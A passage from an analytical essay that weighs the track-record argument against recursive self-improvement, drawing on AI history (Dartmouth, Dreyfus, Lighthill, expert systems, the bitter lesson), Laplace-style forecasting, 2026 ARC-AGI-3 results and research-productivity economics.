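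John von Neumann considered a more general worry in lectures in the late 1940s. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a full description of the product as well as the equipment to build it. It would then have to be more complicated than anything it built, and each generation would be simpler than the last. Von Neumann found a design that avoids this:

1. One part builds whatever a set of instructions describes.
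2. A second part copies any set of instructions.
3. A third part controls the other two and puts the copied instructions into the new machine.
4. If the instructions describe all three parts, the machine builds a complete copy of itself, instructions included.

If the instructions also describe an extra part, the new machine will have that part and so be more complicated than the one that built it. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines more complicated than themselves.

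So a maker need not always be superior to its product. But complexity is not intelligence, and in von Neumann's scheme somebody still has to think of the additional part. A sceptic could suggest that intelligence has a threshold of its own and that humans are below it. The only evidence for this would be that humans have not yet built anything as intelligent as themselves, which is the track-record argument again.

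### How much the human record shows

Chollet counts billions of trials, but almost none of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived tried to design an intelligent machine. Before the 1940s, nobody had an electronic computer to try it with. The failures that matter are those of the people who worked on the problem, a far smaller group whose attempts cover only about seventy years.

The same reasoning would rule out solving any unsolved problem. By 1993, billions of people had lived since Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem, and none had proved it. Andrew Wiles completed a proof the next year. Chollet could fairly reply that Wiles relied on centuries of other people's mathematics, and on Richard Taylor's help to repair a gap in the proof. But a human-level machine could rely on other people's work too. Chollet's remark about Einstein suggests that one contributor can achieve a great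 deal when a problem is ready to be solved.

A human-level machine would also start from a better position than any human has had, because a working design for a human-level mind, which AI researchers have spent decades looking for, would already exist. The machine could study its own code, its training data and the records of which changes had helped. Its owner could make another machine of equal intelligence by copying the files, so the argument's conclusion can be true only if "building an equal" means designing one from scratch. Improving a working design is a different task from finding one, and humans have no record of success or failure at improving a human-level AI.

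Part of the argument holds despite these objections. No individual has come close to building human-level AI, and if it arrives, it will have taken an enormous joint effort. This is a good reason to think that one human-level machine, working alone at human speed, would achieve very little.

### Is designing AI like winning at Go?

Yudkowsky tries to refute the general rule he sees behind Chollet's argument. Under this rule, if civilization has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further on its own. Chess provided a counterexample in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

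AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a more striking exception. People had accumulated knowledge of the board game Go for more than two thousand years. The program began with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. As Yudkowsky notes, no human could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the best players.

A team of people designed AlphaGo Zero and ran it on hardware that many others had made. But any human-level AI will have a similar history, so AlphaGo Zero still counts against the rule. A sceptic now needs a reason to think the rule applies to designing AI.

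One possible reason is that AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games, because the rules of Go never change, a computer can play a whole game quickly, and the winner is always clear. An AI designer gets far fewer attempts at full scale, since training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Another is that it is less clear what counts as success in AI design. When Lex Fridman brought up AlphaGo on his podcast, Chollet allowed that rapid growth in ability was "probably possible to some extent" within one specific kind of task.

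The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, thinks AI research does have clear measures of success. His main example is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, which a computer can score automatically. He also suggests testing how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

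Cindy Wu objects that somebody must first define a measure that a system can't satisfy by cheating. She considers this most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that improvements in AI tend to be general, so they show up on many measures at once. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, came out of translation research and also worked well for predicting text and generating images.

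Wu also doubts that AI could easily produce the training data it would need. Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating artificial text, which required no expertise outside machine learning.

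This makes AI design seem more like Go, because a machine could test many small ideas against an automatic score. But predicting text is only a stand-in for being good at research, whereas the aim of Go is to win. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. AlphaGo Zero is a good counterexample to Chollet's rule, but it provides little evidence of how quickly a machine could improve AI.

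### Copies of a human-level machine

The strongest reply to the track-record argument is that the machine's owner could copy it. Chollet says that an individual can't build a greater intelligence but a civilization perhaps can, and copying lets software go from being like an individual to being like a civilization. Boaz Barak made an early version of this reply in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a blog post published a few weeks after Chollet's essay. Barak argued that a simulated population of even average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

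Chan and colleagues reach their figure of at least millions of researchers by measuring work in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model generates. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. The calculation is then

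10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers

The tokens needed for a day's work might be ten times higher or lower, so the full range is 2 million to 200 million.

This calculation assumes that the company uses all of this computing power for research and none for its customers, and that running costs stay near today's level. If those costs were a thousand times higher, the central estimate would fall to 20,000, still more researchers than a leading company employs. The weakest assumption is probably that a model that generates 500,000 tokens in eight hours has done as much as a top researcher would in that time. Nobody knows how many tokens a future system would need to do that work.

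Even if the number is right, 20 million copies might not equal a research community of 20 million people. Human researchers have different training and hunches, so some may succeed where others fail, while copies of one model will tend to share the same blind spots. Chan and colleagues point out that additional researchers may duplicate one another's work, that some problems have to be solved in sequence, and that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

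In 1999 Kasparov won a single chess game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with the help of four strong players. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky uses the game to show that one mind can beat a thousand times as much brain matter. But it also shows that thousands of minds may add up to less than one slightly better mind, which weakens any argument that relies on copies. Yudkowsky attributes the crowd's loss to the slowness of human speech, and copies of a program could exchange information much faster. They also wouldn't have to learn everything from the beginning, as each new human does.

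Chiang also argued in his essay that because only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics, a company might have to create several thousand human-equivalent AIs to get one with that ability. It might even need billions to match the inventiveness of the whole human race. This would be a serious obstacle if every AI had to be created separately, but once a company had one AI with the ability of a good physicist, it could copy that one.

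Copies could also run faster than people. Yudkowsky guesses, without measurements to support the figure, that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress by a factor of fifty, because they would still have to wait for experiments. His example illustrates how a large gain can remain after a large loss of efficiency. If 20 million copies together achieved only a thousandth of what 20 million separate researchers could, they would do the work of 20,000 people. That would answer the track-record argument, since the human record concerns individuals working alone. Whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly further progress gets harder.

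### What past failures imply about future success

We can also ask how much a record of failure should lower our expectations. One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky explains in his reply while making a different point. The rule applies to repeated trials that all have the same unknown chance of success, when every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

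1/(N + 2)

To find the chance of at least one success in the next k trials, we first multiply together the chances of failing each time:

(N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) × … × (N + k)/(N + k + 1) = (N + 1)/(N + k + 1)

Nearly everything cancels. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

k/(N + k + 1)

Suppose each year since the mid-1950s counts as one failed attempt to build human-level AI. After 70 failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of success of 30/101, or about 30%, in the next 30 years and 70/141, or about 50%, in the next 70. In general, the rule gives roughly even odds that a long run of failures will end before it doubles in length.

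The answer depends heavily on what counts as a trial. In the table, the rows about years give the estimated chance that humanity will build human-level AI. The rows about individuals give the estimated chance that at least one of Chan and colleagues' 20 million copies would design such a system. The figure of 100,000 past AI researchers is assumed for the example.

| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Further trials | Chance of at least one success |
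|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| One decade | 7 | 3 | 27% |
| Every person who has ever lived, then each copy | 100 billion | 20 million | 0.02% |
| Every past AI researcher, then each copy | 100,000 | 20 million | 99.5% |
| Every past AI researcher, then all the copies together | 100,000 | 1 | 0.001% |

Switching from years to decades makes little difference. Leaving out the people who never tried raises the chance from 0.02% to 99.5%. But the 99.5% figure treats every copy as an independent attempt. If the copies are so alike that they all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 0.001%. None of these figures is a serious forecast, because the single observation that nobody has succeeded yet is compatible with almost any answer.

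Laplace's rule also can't support the claim that success is impossible, because the chance of success it gives approaches 100% as more future years are considered. A sceptic would have to start with some belief in impossibility. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that human-level AI is impossible, and otherwise follow Laplace's rule. After 70 failed years, they should be almost 99% sure that it is impossible. This is weaker support for the sceptic than it appears, because it results mostly from the rule's initial optimism. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, so it treats a long run of failures as unlikely if success is possible.

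Tom Davidson tried to correct this in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He asked what someone should expect if they had known since 1956 only how much effort was going into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI. His bar for AGI was software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson chose the initial chance of success by looking at other ambitious research projects and technologies. If that chance is 1/m, the formula becomes

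k/(N + k + m − 1)

Laplace's rule has m = 2. Davidson preferred an m of about 300 when each trial is a year. With 70 failures, this lowers the chance of success in the next 30 years from 30% to 7.5%. The failures also become much weaker evidence of impossibility. Someone who began with a 50% belief that human-level AI was impossible would raise that only to 55%, because they never expected quick success.

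Davidson also counted trials by the amount of research or computing power instead of by years. Both had been growing quickly, so a future year contained more trials than a past one, which raised the estimates. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and plausible choices of assumptions gave between 1% and 18%. He deliberately excluded how capable AI systems had already become by 2021, so these figures show only what the record of failure supports.

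## Seventy years of attempts to build human-level AI

Davidson's method counts failures regardless of their cause, but the cause matters. If a project fails because computers are too slow, that is little evidence about whether it would fail thirty years later, whereas an impossible project will keep failing however fast computers get. Several times since 1956, people have tried to work out which kind of failure was behind a run of disappointing results, and we can now check many of their answers.

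### The Dartmouth summer

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a grant application. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for money for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

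The group expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems that summer, though people sometimes claim that they hoped to finish the job. Even a significant advance was optimistic, since ten people working for two months do less than two years of one person's work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon arrived partway through with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. According to KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*, it was the only substantial program demonstrated there.

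The proposal's most testable claim is about hardware. McCarthy and colleagues accepted that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory, but thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of them. The IBM 704, one of the best scientific computers of the time, could do about 12,000 additions a second. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken an IBM 704 about 800 billion years. No programmer in 1956 could have used the methods behind today's best systems, though somebody may yet find a program that would have made the 704 intelligent.

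Calculations that treat each year since the 1950s as one failed attempt at human-level AI are weaker if the methods that work need a huge amount of computation, because the early decades then hardly count as attempts.

### Dreyfus and the alchemists

In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon were leading there. According to Brey (2001), the contact came through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) examined game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early success followed by stagnation in most of them.

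Hubert Dreyfus's favourite example of slow progress in AI was chess. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat a program that Newell and Simon had written with their colleague J. C. Shaw. By 1965 programs played just as badly on a full-sized board as the Los Alamos program had on its small one. Research on machine translation had cost five government agencies about $16 million in ten years, and the researchers had mainly learned how complicated language is.

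Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. Programs worked by "counting out", or going through possibilities one at a time. People do this too, but only after noticing something worth calculating, such as an enemy rook that looks weak. A programmer could try to make the machine notice the same thing by defining "danger", but whether a piece is in danger depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a checkmate is coming, and the programmer can't define all of these without referring to pieces in danger. Dreyfus argued that a definition good enough for strong chess would send the program into a loop. Language has the same problem, because the meaning of each word depends on a context made up of other words.

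He concluded that digital computers, which handle only discrete and unambiguous items, could manage some kinds of task and not others.

| Kind of task | Dreyfus's examples | What he expected of digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | Word-by-word dictionaries | Success | Success |
| Simple formal tasks | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Success | A computer solved draughts completely in 2007 |
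| Complex formal tasks | Chess, Go | A little success | Programs beat the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016 and 2017 |
| Informal tasks | Translation, riddles, recognizing distorted patterns | Failure | Programs now do all of these well |

One part of Dreyfus's argument has survived. Nobody has produced a really good translator or image recognizer by writing down explicit rules, although many people tried for decades. His mistake was to attribute the limits of the programs of his time to the computers that ran them. The numbers inside a neural network are discrete and a digital computer multiplies them in the ordinary way, but no single number stands for "danger" or for the meaning of a word. Dreyfus quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's idea of a computer whose individual components would not carry out simple, easily described functions. Neural networks fit that description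 fairly well, even though they run on digital chips.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also has the division of labour that Dreyfus saw in human chess players. A neural network picks out promising moves, and a search procedure works out where they lead. Dreyfus was right that good play needs both, but he thought a human would have to pick out the promising moves.

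In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligence also depends on having a body, needs and a place in the human world. He published revised editions in 1979 and 1992, according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. Language models have no bodies, yet they handle everyday situations far better than he would have predicted. A defender of Dreyfus could correctly answer that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, but this implies that a machine can get much of the benefit of a body from what people write.

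AI researchers reacted angrily. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden the difficulties. Dreyfus had written in December 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, but in 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him.

Dreyfus concluded that AI researchers were working at the wrong level, not that nobody would ever build an intelligent machine. Alchemists failed for centuries to turn lead into gold, he wrote, but physicists did it after people had given up alchemy and gone down to the level of the atomic nucleus.

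### Lighthill's combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's AI work, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months on the survey that opens *Lighthill Report*, the symposium volume by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). Researchers had told him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but he was not impressed. He wrote that recognizing handwriting seemed completely out of reach, that the large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that the best chess programs were only as good as an English county club player.

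The general cause, he thought, was that researchers had ignored the combinatorial explosion. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks n moves ahead has to consider about

35ⁿ positions.

A program that examines a million positions a second needs a second and a half to look four moves ahead, 26 days to look eight ahead, and about 107,000 years to look twelve ahead. A computer a thousand times as fast lets it look only about two moves further. Lighthill argued that faster computers would therefore bring little, and that programs succeeded only when people gave them a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. He reported a general view that nobody should expect the twentieth century to produce a system that could learn to handle a large body of knowledge.

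That forecast was correct. The survey also badly damaged British AI, which took almost a decade to regain its standing with the academic establishment. But the combinatorial explosion turned out to be a weaker barrier than Lighthill believed. McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about it from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. One such device, alpha-beta pruning, drops a move as soon as the program finds a reply that refutes it. In the best case, looking twelve moves ahead then requires examining about 3.7 billion positions, which takes about an hour at a million positions a second, instead of 107,000 years.

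McCarthy was also wrong about chess. He thought that master-level play would take more than better search, and that programs would need to recognize the patterns human players call ideas. He stood to lose £250 if chess programs did not improve enough by 1978, and he lost it when David Levy, a Scottish master, beat the best program available that year. In 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by examining around 200 million positions a second. Both Lighthill and McCarthy had underestimated what search could do on fast enough hardware.

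Lighthill was more perceptive about language. Terry Winograd, a student at MIT, had recently revived many researchers' hopes with a program that could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks on a table. Lighthill admired the work but predicted that the method would not extend to wider subjects, because the program needed detailed knowledge of everything it talked about. He was right about that method. Computers learned to converse about wider subjects only decades later, when language models learned the necessary knowledge from text, so nobody had to enter it by hand.

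### The expert-systems boom

Lighthill had praised one program in particular, DENDRAL, which used a great deal of expert knowledge about chemistry to work out the structure of compounds. In the 1980s a whole industry tried the same approach. Engineers interviewed specialists, wrote down what they learned as thousands of if-then rules, and sold the results as expert systems. British funding also returned, under the heading "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

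Some of these systems worked. The best known was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to choose the parts for customers' computer orders. By most accounts, it saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. But the market began to collapse in 1987, and many of the AI companies went out of business over the next few years.

Part of the collapse was due to hardware prices and has no bearing on whether machines can think. Many expert systems ran on expensive computers built for the programming language Lisp, and by 1987 ordinary workstations could do the same work for much less money. The makers of the Lisp computers would have been in trouble even if the software had been excellent.

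But the software had problems too. XCON's rules had to change with every new product, so Digital needed a permanent staff to maintain them. Expert systems also could not detect when a question fell outside their knowledge. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat gave the example of a medical program that might diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty old car.

People drew three conclusions. Many investors decided that AI did not work, though only one method had failed. Lenat decided that programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write all of it down by hand. His staff entered millions of statements over nearly four decades, but Cyc never came close to human-level AI. Other researchers decided that people could not enter knowledge fast enough and that machines would have to learn it from data. Later results best support this third conclusion.

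### Turing's child machine

Turing foresaw the difficulty before any of these projects began. In his 1950 paper, he guessed that a program able to pass for human in conversation might need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, provided they discarded none of their work. He thought a quicker method would be desirable.

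Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. The program might be fairly simple, because education would supply the rest. He did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and see if it did better. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who worked out why a machine did badly could choose a change to fix it.

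If people find human-level AI through a search in which nearly all the machines fail, including those that lead to the successful one, we should expect a long series of failures first. The record of failure would then give us no reason to think the next seventy years will resemble the last seventy.

Anyone can call a failure a step toward success. Dreyfus complained that by the standards of AI researchers, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. The optimistic reading is useful as evidence only if its supporters predict which attempts will fail and which will succeed.

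### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, proposed such a rule. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern that he thinks has recurred for seventy years:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
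3. After a while, progress levels off.
4. A breakthrough comes from a general method, search or learning, that can use far more computation.

He gives the falling price of computation as the main reason. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a program only by adding knowledge, but much more computing power becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. The lesson is bitter because the winning method makes little use of what the researchers understood about the problem.

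Computer chess supports Sutton's argument, though less clearly than he suggests. Deep Blue won by massive search, but its designers also gave it a scoring function with thousands of chess features, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. AlphaZero provided clearer evidence in 2017, when it learned chess from the rules alone and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. Stockfish's developers later added their own neural network, and in 2023 they removed the last of the hand-written scoring rules.

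Go is stronger evidence for his view. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first studied human games. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by self-play, beat that version 100 games to none. But self-play still left gaps. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15 with a trick that another program had discovered and that most human players would have noticed.

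Speech recognition changed more slowly than Sutton's short account implies. In the 1970s the US defence research agency funded a competition among speech systems, and the one that met its targets, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, still relied on hand-built pronunciations and grammar. Statistical methods took over in the 1980s, and neural networks replaced most of them in the 2010s. Lighthill had declared the money wasted just as researchers were trying out the methods that would eventually work.

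The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites an analysis of twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. It also cites a reinforcement learning study in which general techniques for stabilizing training did much better than techniques specific to the field. The conference analysis is fairly weak support, since what researchers choose to publish partly follows fashion.

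The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He thinks human ingenuity has only moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks, then the usual choice for recognizing images, work well because people designed them to recognize an object anywhere in the picture. People also choose and label the training data. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work, and he wanted to count the total cost of each method, including electricity.

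Later work partly weakened Brooks's example. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that the vision transformer, a network with much less of this built-in design, could match the best convolutional networks. But it needed about 300 million training images to do so, and Brooks wanted to count that kind of requirement. He also warned that Moore's law was slowing. AI companies have since kept computation growing, but largely by spending more money, whereas Sutton's argument relied on computation getting cheaper.

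Sutton is right that computation has usually worked better than researchers' theories about a subject, and Brooks is also right that somebody still has to invent the learning method. Search and learning were available in principle from the 1950s, but it took people decades to find versions that improved steadily with more computing power.

### Are language models an example?

Sutton is not sure that language models are a success for the bitter lesson, though they look like its greatest one and many people have used his essay to justify making them larger. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that these models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in huge amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo. He thinks a language model has no real goal and cannot be surprised,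 because nothing that happens to it in use changes what it will do next time. He quoted Turing's wish for a machine that learns from experience.

Patel answered that human text gives a model a good starting point from which to learn by trial and error. Without that starting point, he argued, a model faced with a hard problem would almost never find a right answer by chance, so it would have nothing to learn from. He pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, since a program can work out the consequences of its assumptions without finding out how the world behaves. He accepted that starting with human knowledge need not do harm, but said that in practice it always had.

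So far the evidence favours Patel in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody has built a system that reached this level in mathematics without first learning from human text. But Sutton's claim is about what will come later, and people who wrote their own chess knowledge into programs were also ahead for a long time before they lost that lead.

In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expected another age of research from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). If he is right, more computation will not be enough without new ideas.

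The record therefore supports a narrower claim than "failure is a stage on the way". In chess, Go and speech recognition, computation-heavy methods beat those built on human expertise, usually after critics had declared the problem close to hopeless. But Sutton chose these cases because they had been solved. His list can't include unsolved problems, such as building a robot that could do the housework in any home, so it can't show how often search and learning fail.

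His argument also gives reasons both for and against the singularity hypothesis. If computation has mattered more than clever researchers, human-level AI may be closer than their past failures suggest. But millions of artificial researchers might then add less than their numbers imply, unless they could also get more computers.

### Has anyone built it yet?

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and declared that the age of AGI had begun. Much of the argument since has been about ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet helped to found. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Human testers could solve every environment.

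Earlier models could hardly do it at all. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading score was 0.50%, as R&D World reports. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has two scores for Astra, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the test:

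| Harness | What the model keeps between steps | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | Only the notes it chooses to write | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider adapter, using OpenAI's own features | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% | about $19,000 |

The fair score for comparing Astra with other companies' models is 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for resting its claim on the higher score. But the higher score is relevant to whether people have built something that can do these tasks, because a model together with its memory software is still a machine. With OpenAI's adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

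ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called the result a "meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI printed on its launch page. But unlike most work, the test's environments are small and predictable, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, also disputes that Astra is AGI, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported in September. Sceptics can no longer use the low scores of early 2026 as an argument, however, because a test that looked like a serious obstacle in April had largely been solved by September.

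The clearest missing ability is learning on the job. A new employee gets better at the work over several months, whereas a language model starts each task much as it started the last, apart from any notes or records its software supplies. Patel, who defended language models against Sutton, agreed in 2025 that all mammals can do this and AI systems can't. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory on the Hendrycks scale reflects the same weakness. Astra's adapter helps it remember earlier steps within a run, but this still falls far short of what a person learns in ten years in a job.

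If human-level AI means matching humans at roughly every intellectual task, nobody has shown that it exists, so the premise that humans have never built it still stands. But the premise is much riskier than it was in 1965 or 1973. Critics then could point to translation, speech and chess as things computers did poorly, and computers now do all three well. The list of missing abilities is shorter today, and companies are spending heavily to add them.

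The track-record argument, however, is about individuals, and thousands of people worked on Astra. Even if its successor learned on the job and passed every test anyone could think of, nobody would have built it alone. A sceptic could keep using the premise after human-level AI had arrived, but by then it would show only that such machines take a large organization to build.

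## Reasons to expect progress to slow after human-level AI

Even if a company built human-level AI and put millions of copies to work on designing something better, an intelligence explosion might not follow. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt: the claim needs stronger evidence than its supporters have offered, ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, resources and the laws of physics set limits, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Walsh and Chollet add objections about how minds improve.

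Some of these objections imply that progress wouldn't speed up much, while others imply that it would speed up but stop accelerating long before machines were as far ahead of people as the singularity hypothesis predicts.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone looks at the particular evidence for it. He considers the singularity hypothesis extraordinary because it requires very fast growth that continues for a long time. Two of its supporters, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, require intelligence to reach at least 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Thorstad doesn't claim that such growth is physically impossible, but he says that supporters owe us many excellent reasons to believe the hypothesis, not just a few suggestive ones.

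Some versions of the claim are more improbable than others. Intelligence has never grown a thousandfold in a few years, but other kinds of large acceleration have happened. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) compare the possible effect of AI to that of the Industrial Revolution, when economic growth sped up about tenfold. Thorstad's demand is fair for the full singularity hypothesis but has less force against a tenfold speed-up of AI research. It is also a rule for weighing evidence, so it doesn't by itself give a reason to expect a slowdown.

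### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People first catch the fish that are near the surface and easy to fool, which leaves deeper, warier fish that take longer to catch. On this analogy, researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take longer.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how quickly this happens. They split growth into two parts:

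growth rate = effective researchers × research productivity

If a technology improves by the same percentage every year while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, which amounts to steady growth of 35% a year with continuous compounding. To measure research effort, they divided the total research and development spending of the major chip companies and equipment makers by the wage of a highly educated worker, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find*, a set of slides about the paper. This gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired, so rising salaries don't count as extra effort. By this measure, effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by the same factor, which is almost 7% a year, or a halving every ten years.

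This result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the number of transistors on the best chip meant adding about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972. Someone who counted transistors instead of doublings would conclude that chip researchers had become far more productive.

Thorstad cites similar declines in two other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. In agriculture, rich countries raised their research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so the same spending produced only about half as much growth. The drug figures probably exaggerate the problem, because some of the extra spending pays for proof that new drugs work, which US law has required from companies since 1962.

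Thorstad thinks artificial researchers could escape part of the decline, since they wouldn't have to spend ever longer learning what is already known. But he argues that the main difficulty lies in the problems rather than the people working on them, so even better researchers would have fewer easy problems left to solve.

The usual reply is that a growing number of researchers can make up for falling productivity. Suppose the chip industry's researchers had been programs running on the chips they designed. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If the same budget then ran three million times as many researchers, each achieving an eighteenth as much, progress would be about 165,000 times as fast as at the start. That number isn't realistic, because twice as many transistors don't support twice as many useful researchers, and somebody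 still has to build the chip factories. But the example shows that an eighteenfold fall in productivity isn't enough to rule out an acceleration. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder. Economists summarize this balance in one ratio, the returns to research effort.

Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument about the whole economy. Normally money can buy more machines but not more people, so each additional machine adds less than the last. If AI can do people's jobs, money can buy workers too, including researchers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay critical of the argument, explains how it allows for falling research productivity. With technology unchanged, a 1% increase in everything money can buy raises output by α%, and α may be below 1 because some inputs,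 such as land, stay fixed. The same increase also pays for more research, which eventually improves technology by about 0.32%, an estimate from Bloom and colleagues. The total effect on output is then roughly

α + 0.32 percent

Growth becomes hyperbolic if this total is above 1, which requires α to be above only 0.68. With α at 0.8, for example, doubling the inputs multiplies output by about 2.17. Some of that output buys more machines and artificial workers, so the next round of growth is larger. This happens even though research productivity across the US economy has been halving every 13 years.

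The essay's main objection is that the 0.32 would not stay constant. It comes from an economy with human researchers, and each additional AI worker might add less than the last until the figure approached zero. The model is also very sensitive to the total, since growth runs to infinity if it is slightly above 1 but eventually settles down if it is slightly below. The essay also warns that growth in one business need not spread to the whole economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to make pizza more efficiently, but at some point people want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with those.

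These are good reasons to doubt that growth would become infinite. But even the essay predicts an "intelligence explosion" and a quite dramatic, temporary rise in economic growth. It expresses doubt only that the world economy could keep growing by 30% a year, Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth. They aren't highly confident of that outcome either, because regulation or shortages of land, energy and capital might prevent it. Their result also concerns goods and services, so it doesn't show that any machine would become vastly more intelligent.

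Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, though it could end one early. Thorstad accepts that falling productivity may not matter much for research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. He is concerned with improvement by many orders of magnitude, over which even a slow decline compounds into a large one.

### Bottlenecks

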